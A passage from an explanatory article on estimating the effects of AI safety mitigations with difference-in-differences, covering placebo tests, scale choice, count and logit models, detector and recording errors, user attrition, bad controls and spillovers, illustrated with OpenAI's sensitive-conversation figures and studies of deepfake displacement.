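Imputation never reversed the sign of an effect, though in 6% of studies it gave less than half the original estimate. Allowing for imperfect trends weakened the results more. A joint test of the earlier coefficients rejected parallel trends in 27% of the 44 studies where it was possible, and in at least six studies the assumption looked highly implausible. Among the studies that were still significant with imputation, the median breakdown value was only 0.10. One of the more robust results, with a breakdown value of 2.5, was that Asian American candidates for Congress receive a larger share of their donations from Asian donors.

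Chiu and colleagues stress that most of the other 34 studies lacked the data to distinguish an effect from a mild divergence in trends, so these figures don't mean that those studies were wrong. Many of the original results were also only just significant, so a small change was enough to overturn them. Still, a company with a dozen regions and half a year of logs should expect a similar problem. Its choice of estimator for a staggered rollout will probably matter less than whether the effect is large compared with the usual fluctuations in the differences between regions.

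### False launch dates and unrelated harms

A placebo check applies the same method where the true effect must be zero. One way is to use a false, earlier launch date and leave out the months after the real launch, as Corpus and colleagues did with the Change.org tool. Borusyak and colleagues point out that this is intuitively appealing and rightly uses only untreated observations.

The result can depend on the false date. With a false launch at the start of month 3, the average gap rises from 29.5 in months 1 and 2 to 30.5 in months 3 and 4, a false effect of +1. With a false launch at the start of month 2, it rises from 27 to an average of 31, a false effect of +4. A company that reports only the month 3 result gives too favourable an impression. Like the pre-trend test, a placebo date can miss a real divergence. Chiu and colleagues hid the last few periods before treatment and predicted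 them from the remaining untreated data. They found a significant false effect in a quarter of 44 studies. This was slightly fewer than with the joint test, partly because hiding data makes the check weaker.

The other kind of placebo uses a harm that the mitigation should not affect. Unlike a false date, it can reveal shocks that arrive at the same time as the launch. If the filter blocks only sexual images, the company can repeat the calculation for requests to write phishing emails. Suppose these fell from 12 to 9 in segment A and from 4 to 3 in segment B:

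(9 − 12) − (3 − 4) = −2

The filter seems to have prevented phishing, which it can't do, so something else may have reduced misuse more among free accounts in month 5. That may also explain part of the −12. The check is informative only if the same influences affect both harms. It also fails if users whom the filter blocks turn to phishing instead.

However, phishing fell by exactly a quarter in both segments. On a proportional scale the check finds no false effect at all.

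### Absolute or proportional changes

The image harm has the same ambiguity. As calculated earlier, if A's rate would have fallen without the filter by the same amount as B's, to 38, the filter's effect is −12. If it would have fallen by the same proportion, to 32, the effect is −6. Proportional changes seem more natural when both segments get a better model that refuses a fixed share of harmful requests. Equal absolute changes make more sense if, for instance, both segments lost the same number of abusers per 100,000 conversations.

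The scale also affects how robust the result is. The ratio of A's rate to B's was 3.45, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 in months 1 to 4, and 3.25 in month 5. The estimated effect is a 19% fall in this ratio from month 4 to month 5, but the ratio had already risen by 22% between months 1 and 2. The breakdown value is only about 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.4 for absolute changes.

Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna work out when the choice makes no difference in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*. Let F_A1(y) be the share of units in group A whose harm without the mitigation is at most *y* in period 1, and define the other three shares in the same way. Parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of the values if and only if

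F_A2(y) − F_A1(y) = F_B2(y) − F_B1(y) for every *y*

Average harm must change equally in both groups, and so must the share of units below any given level of harm.

There are essentially three ways to meet this condition. The groups can have the same distribution of harm as each other in each period, as they would under random assignment. Each group's distribution can stay the same over time. Or both groups can combine, in the same proportions, units that are effectively randomised and units whose distribution never changes. In Roth and Sant'Anna's example of the third case, average earnings start at 22.65 in one group and 51.10 in the other, and rise by 10.47 in both. The average logarithm of earnings rises by 0.50 in both.

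The two segments don't fit the first two cases, since A was much worse than B and harm was falling in both. The mixture is possible but would be a strange coincidence. Sometimes the logs can rule out all three cases. The condition implies what group A's distribution would have been without the mitigation, and no part of that distribution can be negative. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to US minimum wages. For 2007 to 2015, the implied share of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour was negative, so the scale clearly mattered (p < 0.001). For 2010 to 2015, they found no such contradiction (p = 0.29), though that doesn't prove the scale didn't matter.

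Earlier trends often don't show whether to assume parallel trends in absolute or proportional terms. If A's rate had stayed at 40 and B's at 10 for a year, their trends would have been parallel on both scales, and the scales would disagree only once B's rate moved. Past months in which harm rose or fell everywhere are more useful. If a jailbreak had once raised B's rate from 10 to 15, a rise in A's rate from 40 to 45 would favor the absolute scale, while a rise to 60 would favor the proportional one.

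Even when each observation is a single conversation, either harmful or not, assuming equal changes in the probability of harm is different from assuming equal proportional changes. Roth and Sant'Anna show that for a yes-or-no outcome, parallel trends is unaffected by how the analyst codes "yes" and "no". But their result doesn't cover taking the logarithm of a segment's harm rate, because that is not a recoding of single conversations.

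### Models for counts and yes-or-no outcomes

An analyst who prefers proportional changes could run the usual regression on the logarithm of the harm rate, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, and many accounts or small regions have months without any recorded harm. A Poisson model uses the counts themselves. With n_it for the number of conversations, it sets

expected harmful events = n_it · exp(a_i + f_t + b·D_it)

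Unit and period constants now multiply the harm rate instead of adding to it. *Concerns in DID*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a version with one constant per group and credits the underlying assumption of parallel trends in ratios to Wooldridge. The mitigation changes harm by exp(b) − 1. In the example, segment B gives a common factor of 0.8, so

exp(b) = (26/40) / 0.8 = 0.8125

which is a reduction of about 19%, from 32 to 26.

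A logit model is the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an account had any harmful conversation in a month. It adds the constants to the logarithm of the odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). Logit and Poisson models give nearly the same answer for very rare harms, because the odds and the probability are then almost equal, but not for common outcomes. *A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes* (2024) shows that equal changes on a logit-type scale generally don't produce equal changes in the average outcome, unless nothing changes over time or the groups were alike at the start.

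Subtracting each unit's mean removes the unit constant a_i exactly in a linear regression, but not in a logit model. The analyst therefore has to estimate a_i for every account from perhaps two or three months of data, and errors in these estimates can bias b. Adding accounts doesn't help, because each one adds another constant to estimate. Arkhangelsky and Imbens describe this incidental-parameters problem as especially challenging in short panels with discrete outcomes.

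The bias can be large. Suppose a company follows accounts for one month without a filter and one month with it, and nothing else changes. Among the accounts with harm in exactly one of the two months, 300 had it before the filter and 100 had it after. The odds that the harm came in the later month are 100/300. In a logit model these odds equal exp(b), where b is the filter's coefficient, whatever the accounts' constants are. The filter therefore cut the odds of harm to a third of what they were.

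A logit regression with a separate constant for each account gives a different answer. For an account with harm in one of two months, the two fitted probabilities must add up to one, so the fitted constant is a_i = −b/2. The fitted odds of harm in the month with the filter are then exp(−b/2 + b) = exp(b/2). Setting these equal to the observed odds of 100/300 gives exp(b) = (1/3)² = 1/9. The estimated reduction in the odds is therefore ninefold when the true reduction is threefold, and adding a million accounts would not correct the error.

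Conditional logit avoids the error by making the first calculation. It takes each account's number of harmful months as given and asks only in which months they fell, so a_i drops out. The same step works for the Poisson model. Given a unit's total number of harmful events, the expected share in period *t* is

n_it·exp(f_t + b·D_it) / Σ_s n_is·exp(f_s + b·D_is)

The factor exp(a_i) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For other nonlinear models, Arkhangelsky and Imbens point to methods that approximately correct the bias or give a range for the effect.

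Accounts with no recorded harm contribute nothing to these calculations, because they have no events to divide between the months. Conditional logit also drops accounts with harm in every month. Suppose harm occurs at random in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and each account has 100 conversations a month. Over two months, about 96% of accounts will have no recorded harm, so the estimate will use only the other 4%. If the filter reduces harm by the same proportion everywhere, dropping the accounts without harm loses no information about b. If it works differently on heavy abusers, the estimate will mostly reflect its effect on them. The loss hardly matters when the units are countries, since nearly every country records some harm.

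The company also can't use conditional logit to estimate how many harmful events the filter prevented. A threefold reduction in the odds prevents far more harm in accounts where harm is common than in those where it is rare, and the method removes the constants that distinguish them.

In principle, the analyst needn't choose between adding and multiplying the unit and period effects. Freeman and Kristensen (2026), in *Identification and Estimation in Panel Data Models with Nonparametric Two-Way Fixed Effects*, replace a_i + f_t with an unknown function of a unit effect and a period effect, and estimate the function from the data. The proof requires the numbers of units and periods both to grow without limit. The treatment must also vary in ways that a simple pattern of unit and period effects can't reproduce. A filter that starts on the same day in all treated regions doesn't, so the function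 would absorb its effect.

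## Whether recorded harm means the same thing before and after

Every estimate so far relies on recorded harm, which depends on what a detector finds and whose conversations it scans. Either can change when a mitigation launches, and the estimate then mixes the change in measurement with any change in harm. Even perfectly parallel trends before the launch cannot rule this out.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

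The 65% reduction that OpenAI reported for one of its safety updates comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It estimated that undesired responses, meaning those that don't fully comply with its guidelines, fell by 65% to 80% in the areas it targeted. It also estimated how common such conversations are:

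| Area | Fall in undesired responses | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 65% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The definitions differ even within this table. The first 65% covers a broader range of mental health conversations than psychosis and mania. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

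In a footnote, OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that its system finds), and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. It warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change, and that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones".

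OpenAI measured the reductions against the August 15 version of GPT-5, using taxonomies, which are detailed guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. It did not publish the dates of the two measurement periods, the number of conversations, the precision or recall of its system, or a margin of error. It also published no comparison group, so the figures seem to be before-and-after comparisons. For self-harm, OpenAI credits both the new model and additional safeguards, so the 65% reduction is their combined effect. OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have improved most on the failures that the taxonomies describe.

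OpenAI's pre-deployment tests are easier to interpret. For its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also ran its new tests on the earlier August model, so both versions faced the same prompts and the same kind of automated grader. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% for mental health and from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance. But OpenAI chose unusually hard cases and notes that the error rates don't represent average production traffic.

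Later publications mostly add more tests, except for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card, which reports early online measurements for the same three areas. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives no new production rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but only in internal evaluations. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes that help ChatGPT connect warning signs across separate conversations. If OpenAI's detector also used such notes, it would start to flag conversations that had previously looked harmless.

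Changing the definition alone can greatly change the recorded rate. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied one AI classifier to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The share that qualified was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health. A company that broadened its definition in the month it launched a mitigation could hide the mitigation's effect.

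### Missed harm and false alarms

With all quantities per 100,000 conversations,

recorded harm = detection rate × true harm + false alarms

When a harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even with a good detector. In a hand-checked sample, McBain and colleagues' classifier found 87% of the mental health conversations and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. Those error rates are tolerable for a common topic, but if a harm occurred in 10 of 100,000 conversations, a detector with the same rates would find about 9 real cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

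Suppose a company has a much better detector, which finds 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 50 harmless ones per 100,000. A filter then reduces true harm from 10 to 5:

before: 0.8·10 + 50 = 58

after: 0.8·5 + 50 = 54

Subtraction removes constant false alarms, just as it removes a unit's lasting traits. The recorded fall of 4 is 80% of the true fall of 5. But the recorded proportional fall is only 4/58, or about 7%, although harm has halved. This is a reason to measure absolute changes, or at least not to use logarithms or a Poisson model on a record that is mostly false alarms. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI's system wrongly marked a constant share of responses as undesired, the true reductions were larger than the recorded 65% to 80%.

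The detector's errors may not stay constant, however. Suppose the mitigation makes the chatbot mention crisis helplines more often, and the detector reacts to those words. If false alarms rise to 60, the later figure is

0.8·5 + 60 = 64

Recorded harm has risen by 6 although true harm has halved. Now suppose the filter achieves nothing, but users learn wordings that get past both the filter and the detector, so that the detection rate falls to 40%. The later figure is then 0.4·10 + 50 = 54, the same as when the filter worked.

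A comparison group helps if the detector changes everywhere at once. In a region without the filter, where true harm stays at 10, the same rise in false alarms would take the record from 58 to 68. Difference-in-differences gives (64 − 58) − (68 − 58) = −4, which is again 80% of the true effect. A change in the detection rate doesn't cancel so neatly. If a filter has no effect and true harm stays the same in both groups, the estimate is

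change in detection rate × (true harm in A − true harm in B)

If true harm stays at 40 in segment A, which gets the filter, and 10 in segment B, which doesn't, an update that raises detection from 80% to 90% in both segments increases recorded harm by 4 in A and 1 in B. Difference-in-differences then gives a false effect of +3, and the filter looks harmful because A had more undetected harm before the update.

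Detection rates that differ between units can distort estimates even if the rates never change. Suppose a detector finds 80% of harm in English and 40% in Portuguese. If a filter reduces true harm by 5 in both Canada and Brazil, recorded harm falls by 4 in Canada and 2 in Brazil, so the filter seems half as effective in Brazil. A constant for each country can't correct this, because the detection rate multiplies true harm.

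### Errors in who had the mitigation

Comparing units with themselves can also make errors in recorded mitigation status more damaging. Most units keep the same status from month to month, so there are few real changes to learn from, but new recording errors appear every month.

Suppose half of 10,000 accounts have a filter, and 200 more get it during one month. The company's records of which accounts have the filter are wrong for a random 1% of accounts each month. These errors barely affect a comparison of accounts within one month, since 99% of the records are right. But each month's errors create about 100 false changes in filter status, so two months produce about 200, as many as the real changes. If the filter's true effect is −10, a regression of changes in harm on recorded changes in status gives about −5.

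Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, derived the general result for first differences. Let V be the variance of the true variable, ρ its correlation between one period and the next, and N the variance of the recording error. If errors are independent of the truth and of one another, then with many units

estimate = true effect × (1 − ρ)·V / ((1 − ρ)·V + N)

When ρ is close to 1, the signal, (1 − ρ)·V, is very small, but the noise stays at N. With more than two periods, subtracting each unit's mean usually loses less of the effect than taking first differences. Comparing periods further apart also helps, because real changes accumulate. If another 200 accounts got the filter every month, a comparison six months apart would give an estimate of about −8.5. But if errors persist, more of them cancel over short gaps, so lengthening the gap can make the bias worse.

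*The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (1989) shows how large this problem can be in real data by comparing the earnings people reported in a US survey with their payroll tax records. True differences accounted for 82% of the variance in men's reported earnings in a single year, but only 65% of the variance in changes between two years. For women, the share fell from 92% to 81%.

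A yes-or-no status doesn't quite fit Griliches and Hausman's formula, because an account that has the filter can only be wrong in one direction. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) notes that such errors are always negatively correlated with the truth. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, show what this can do to an estimate. If trends are parallel between the groups as recorded, difference-in-differences equals

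(share of "on" records that are right) × (effect on treated accounts with the right record)

− (share of "off" records that are wrong) × (effect on treated accounts with the wrong record)

Suppose the filter is on in 90% of the accounts recorded as "on" and in 20% of those recorded as "off". If its effect is −10 in every account, the estimate is −9 + 2 = −7, which is too small but has the right sign. Now suppose the company quietly turned the filter on early where misuse was worst, so that the effect is −10 in the accounts wrongly recorded as "off" and only −2 in the others. The estimate is then −1.8 + 2 = +0.2, which has the wrong sign. Denteh and Kédagni recommend publishing the usual estimate along with a range of effects for plausible error rates. Outsiders who infer launch dates from announcements, as with age prediction in the EU, most need this range.

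### Users who disappear from the log

A mitigation can also change who is in the log. Suppose that of every 100,000 conversations in segment A, 10,000 come from heavy misusers with a harm rate of 310, and the rest come from other users with a rate of 10. Together they produce 31 + 9 = 40 harmful events. A new filter then annoys heavy misusers so much that half of them leave, but it has no effect on the conversations of anyone who stays. The new harm rate is

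(15.5 + 9) / 95,000 = 25.8 per 100,000

This is almost exactly the fall from 40 to 26 in the two-segment example. If half of the ordinary users left instead, the remaining 55,000 conversations would contain 35.5 harmful events, a rate of 64.5. The company would have fewer harmful events than before but a much higher harm rate, so it should look at the number of events as well as the rate.

The number of conversations can change even if no users leave. A user who is refused may open three new conversations to try again, which adds three to the denominator. Other conversations end at the refusal, as Kireyev found, which leaves the detector less text in which to find harm. When age prediction moves accounts between the adult and teen versions, the averages for both change.

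*Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) discusses the same difficulty in research on Napster, an early music-sharing service. The first internet users were younger and richer than those who came later, so a study that ignores this can wrongly attribute to Napster the low music spending of people who would never have bought much. When each period's data come from different people, many popular estimators assume that the mix of people stays the same. According to *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024), Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator makes this assumption.

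Sant'Anna and Xu avoid this assumption by making the comparison separately for each type of person. For each type, the analyst takes its earlier harm rate in the treated group and adds the change for the same type in the comparison group. Averaging these predictions over the mix of types present after the launch gives the expected harm without the mitigation. If rates in the comparison group didn't change, the prediction in the example is

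(5/95)·310 + (90/95)·10 = 25.8

which equals the recorded rate, so the estimated effect is zero. That is correct for the people who stayed, but it leaves out the harm that heavy misusers took with them.

The method is less precise than one that assumes a constant mix, because it can't pool information about users from both periods. Sant'Anna and Xu therefore propose a test that compares the two estimates. They applied it to data on tariffs and bribery at the border between South Africa and Mozambique and found no clear sign of a changing mix. Their estimates were similar to the original study's. The method also requires every type to appear in both groups and both periods, and it can't adjust for types that the company hasn't recorded.

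### Adjusting for something the mitigation changes

Analysts may adjust for how active each account is because heavy users have more opportunity to cause harm. If they use activity measured after the launch, the adjustment can remove part of a filter's effect, because the filter can make people less active.

Economists call such a variable a bad control. In *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) define a bad control as a variable that the treatment affects and that also helps predict how the outcome would have changed without the treatment. They agree with the usual advice not to include bad controls directly, but show that leaving them out can also give the wrong answer.

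Suppose all accounts are heavy users before the launch, and harm falls by 9 in the group with the filter. Without a filter, harm falls by 8 in accounts that become light users and stays the same in the others. In the comparison group, half of the accounts become light users. In the treated group, a quarter would have done so anyway, but with the filter three quarters do. The possible estimates are:

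| Adjustment | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9 − 0.5·(−8) | −5 |
| Activity as recorded after the launch | −9 − 0.75·(−8) | −3 |
| Activity as it would have been without the filter | −9 − 0.25·(−8) | −7 |

Only the last is right, and it depends on an unobserved share. Caetano and colleagues first estimate this share by treating activity as another outcome of the filter. In the simplest case, adjusting for earlier activity is enough, because accounts with the same activity before the launch would have had the same later activity in both groups without the filter. This adjustment fails here because all accounts started as heavy users. The company would need another variable that explains the difference in later activity, such as whether an account has a yearly subscription that keeps its owner active. If no such assumption is believable, the effect remains unknown.

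Caetano and colleagues applied their methods to workers who lost their jobs. Job loss pushed people into lower-ranked occupations, which makes occupation a bad control. With the new methods, the estimated loss of earnings was about 30% smaller than when they controlled for occupation directly or ignored it.

A harm rate per 100,000 conversations already includes a crude adjustment of this kind, because it divides by the number of conversations, which the mitigation can change. Dividing harmful events by the number of accounts that existed before the launch would avoid this problem.

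### Reactions outside the log

A platform's log does not record some consequences of a mitigation. In October 2025, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. If the ban worked, recorded harm in under-18s' open-ended chats would fall to zero, regardless of what happened to them afterward.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for such reactions on Reddit. They compiled 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform changed or ended people's relationships with AI companions. Platforms acted for safety or regulatory reasons in 15 of these events, including the Character.AI ban and the removal of erotic role play from the companion app Replika. Nineteen events had enough discussion to analyze, totaling about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities.

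The method is an interrupted time series, which compares a community's posts after an event with the continuation of their earlier trend. Do and colleagues also used three unrelated communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for general changes in what people write. Averaged over events, they found these immediate changes:

| What posts expressed | Change in odds | 95% interval |
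|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | 0% to +21% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |
| Stress | +5.8% | 0% to +12% |

Suicidal expression increased more when a platform removed or restricted something that users relied on for the relationship. The odds rose by 46% more in those events than in the others, with an interval from 10% to 91%.

These results are a reason to look beyond platform logs when evaluating a restriction, but they don't show that safety measures harm users on balance. The averages include ordinary product updates and shutdowns for lack of money. For most kinds of event, Do and colleagues included only cases with documented complaints, so quieter changes are missing. They measured public posts, not clinical outcomes, and followed them for only two weeks.

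Changes in measurement could also explain part of the increase. Upset users may post more after the event while contented users post as usual, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody feels worse. People mourning a chatbot may also use words that a classifier trained on a suicide-support forum misclassifies as suicidal. Comparison with the three control communities can't rule out either possibility, because the event affects only the companion communities.

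### Keeping the measurement fixed

A company can prevent some of these problems by relabelling its old and new logs with one detector, using the same version, instructions and threshold for both. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a similar procedure for new models. The company takes real conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and measures how often the replies are bad. After release, it repeats the measurement on the new model's real traffic. A change in users can't affect the simulated comparison if both models answer the same messages. However, the simulation covers only one reply, so it can miss how users adapt.

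A fixed detector can still make different errors on new kinds of text, such as replies with more helpline numbers, so the company also needs people to check samples by hand in every unit and period. In the detector example, auditors would find that 8 of the 58 flagged conversations per 100,000 were harmful before the filter, and 4 of the 54 or 64 afterward. Multiplying the number flagged by the share confirmed as harmful correctly shows harm falling by half, from 8 to 4 per 100,000, regardless of any change in false alarms. Reading 1,000 flagged conversations from each period would estimate this fall of 4 with a standard error of about 0.8.

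Missed harm is much harder to audit. In the same example, only 2 of nearly 100,000 unflagged conversations were harmful before the filter, so auditors would have to read about 50,000 to find one. They can save effort by sampling mainly from conversations the detector almost flagged, but they would still miss harms it doesn't recognize at all. If the detection rate has fallen, confirmed cases will exaggerate the filter's benefit.

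Human labels contain errors too. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. McBain and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 94% of conversations, but most conversations were clearly off topic and so easy to agree on. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.65 out of 1. Auditors should read old and new conversations in random order, without seeing the date or region, so that their standards don't shift along with the rollout.

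To deal with changing users, the company can follow the accounts that were active before the launch and keep each one in its original category, even if age prediction later moves it. As in a random holdout, accounts that leave stay in the calculation, with no further events. In the example of the departing misusers, events fall from 40 to 24.5. The company can then see that the whole reduction came from departures, because harm didn't change among those who stayed. However, a fixed group gives no information about new users, and a misuser who returns with a new account will look like someone who stopped.

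## Whether the units are separate and how many there are

A misuser who leaves one account may carry on in another region or product, possibly the one the company uses as a control. Difference-in-differences then compares a unit the mitigation changed directly with one it changed indirectly. Even if nobody moves, four regions with millions of conversations each may supply little more evidence than four observations. Solving both problems together is hard because smaller units give more comparisons but also make it easier for people to move between them.

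### Harm that moves and protection that spreads

Nearly every calculation so far has assumed that there are no spillovers, meaning that one unit's mitigation has no effect on another unit's harm. Write Y_it(D_1, …, D_n) for the harm rate of unit *i* given the mitigation status of all *n* units. The assumption is that only the unit's own status matters:

Y_it(D_1, …, D_n) = Y_it(D_i)

Without it, each region in a four-region rollout has 16 potential outcomes a month instead of two.

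Suppose two regions each have 100,000 conversations and 40 harmful events a month, with no general trend. The company turns on a filter in region A. Harmful events there fall by 12 a month, but 3 of those 12 reappear in region B because some users switch on a VPN that makes them appear to be there.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Region A (filter) | 40 | 28 |
| Region B (no filter) | 40 | 43 |
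| Both regions | 80 | 71 |

Difference-in-differences gives

(28 − 40) − (43 − 40) = −15

The filter reduced harm by 12 in A and by 9 overall, so the estimate exaggerates both effects. It counts the displaced events twice, once as a fall in A and again as a rise in B that A would supposedly also have had without the filter. If all 12 events had moved to B, the estimate would have been −24 and the overall effect zero.

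Displacement is harder to see when the control region is larger. If B had a million conversations a month, the 3 extra events would raise its rate by only 0.3 per 100,000. Difference-in-differences would give −12.3, which is nearly right for A, but the company would probably never notice that a quarter of the harm had moved.

Protection can also spread from one unit to another. Suppose the filter in A helps the company identify and ban its worst misusers, some of whom were also active in B. Harmful events fall by 12 in A and by 4 in B. The estimate is −12 − (−4) = −8, although the company prevented 16 harmful events.

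With equal regions, let *d* be the effect in A and *s* the spillover to B. Then

difference-in-differences = *d* − *s*

total effect = *d* + *s*

An estimate of −15 could mean that *d* is −15 and nothing spilled over. It could also mean that *d* is −9 and *s* is +6, in which case the total effect is only −3.

Products and customer segments are probably less separate than regions, because one person can easily use several. After X limited image generation to paying subscribers, free users could still open Grok's own app. An analyst who used the app as a control for X would double-count everyone who moved there.

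### After the closure of MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for displacement after two events. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. On May 5, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. They treated the two events as one shock and followed the anonymous forum 4chan and two other sites, which they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

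All three sites have separate sections for different kinds of pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control for each deepfake-related section from other sections of the same site, which the law and the shutdown should affect much less. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. On Websites A and B they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted for two months. The 4chan section is a board for requests, and 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, coworker or classmate.

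The p-values come from a permutation test. Treating each section in turn as the affected one, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro divided the average squared gap between the section and its synthetic control after the vote by the same average before the vote. Each p-value is the share of sections, including the deepfake section, whose ratio is at least as large as the deepfake section's.

| Section and weekly outcome | Average gap after the vote | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
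|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: new contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated: new contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities: posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

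In five of the seven comparisons, activity rose and the ratio ranked first. The study counts the 4chan result as significant because 0.100 is the lowest p-value possible with ten boards. That seems too generous, because the request board would rank first one time in ten even if all ten boards were alike.

The timing makes it harder to attribute the increases to the two events. Website A began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, around a March 16 deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to that deadline, the average gaps barely changed, at 763 posts and 103 contributors. The estimated increase therefore doesn't depend on the exact start date, but something other than the House vote may have caused it. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, so its boards were still recovering when the House voted.

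AI image tools were also spreading during these months, which could have made AI sections grow faster than the rest of a site even without a law or shutdown. The permutation test can't rule this out because none of the comparison sections is about AI. Website B's "AI-generated" tag also isn't limited to images of real people, and its "fakes" and "celebrities" tags showed no clear change.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. But they did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to those sites, and the numbers don't fit simple displacement very well. The study cites an earlier count of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes, which averages about 130 posts a week over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week and a total of about 2,560 extra contributors over 23 weeks, though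 this total may count some people more than once. Unless MrDeepfakes was much busier toward the end, people who moved from there can explain only part of the increase.

The net effect of the two events on total deepfake posting remains unknown, because none of the gaps includes the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes. Users who moved may also have posted in the comparison sections, which would make the gaps too small. The study is still good evidence that deepfake posting on these sites did not fall relative to other pornography after the events.

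### Models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face

The copying of banned AI models is more direct evidence of displacement. Civitai is a site where people share image-generation models and adapters, small files that teach a model a style or a person's appearance. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found 33,804 adapters there in January 2025 that were tagged as depicting real people. Civitai banned such models in May 2025. It cited new legislation and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

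Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and that users put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. An analyst who used Hugging Face as a control would calculate

−50,000 − 5,000 = −55,000

while the two sites together lost about 45,000. The ban clearly removed far more models from public view than reappeared on Hugging Face, even if the true number of copies there was several times higher.

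Users also gave the copies names like "Test model" and built a separate website for looking them up, so a search of Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would have missed them. Similarly, a control region's detector can miss displaced harm if users disguise it, and the estimate may then wrongly appear free of spillovers.

The number of public models is also a poor measure of the number of abusive images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) identified over 34,000 such models, mostly on Civitai, and found that users had downloaded them more than 15 million times. The ban can't remove copies on people's own computers, as Wagner and Cetinic point out. It may also have affected the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro were studying, because someone who could no longer download a model in May could have asked for a finished image on 4chan instead.

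### Ways to deal with spillovers

If the company knows where users are likely to go, it can choose a control that they are unlikely to reach. Suppose a third region, C, also has a rate of 40, and few people there speak the languages of A and B. Its rate stays at 40. Comparing each of the other regions with C gives

A: (28 − 40) − (40 − 40) = −12

B: (43 − 40) − (40 − 40) = +3

Adding them gives the total effect of −9. The company can partly check its choice of C by counting the accounts in its logs that were active in A before the filter and in B or C afterward, but this count would miss people who opened new accounts.

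Another option is to combine units that exchange many users. If the company treats A and B as one region, the average rate falls from 40 to 35.5. Compared with C, the effect is −4.5 per 100,000 conversations, or 9 fewer events in the two regions together. A company can do the same in an experiment by randomly assigning whole groups of connected units. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) reports that assigning groups reduced the bias from spillovers in a pricing experiment at Airbnb. The drawback is that combining units leaves fewer of them.

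Kim and colleagues themselves measure each unit's exposure to other units' treatment. They study a ride-hailing company that offers drivers incentives to work in certain zones, which may draw drivers away from neighbouring zones. A zone's exposure is the share of its neighbours that have the incentive:

e_i = Σ_j A_ij·D_j / Σ_j A_ij

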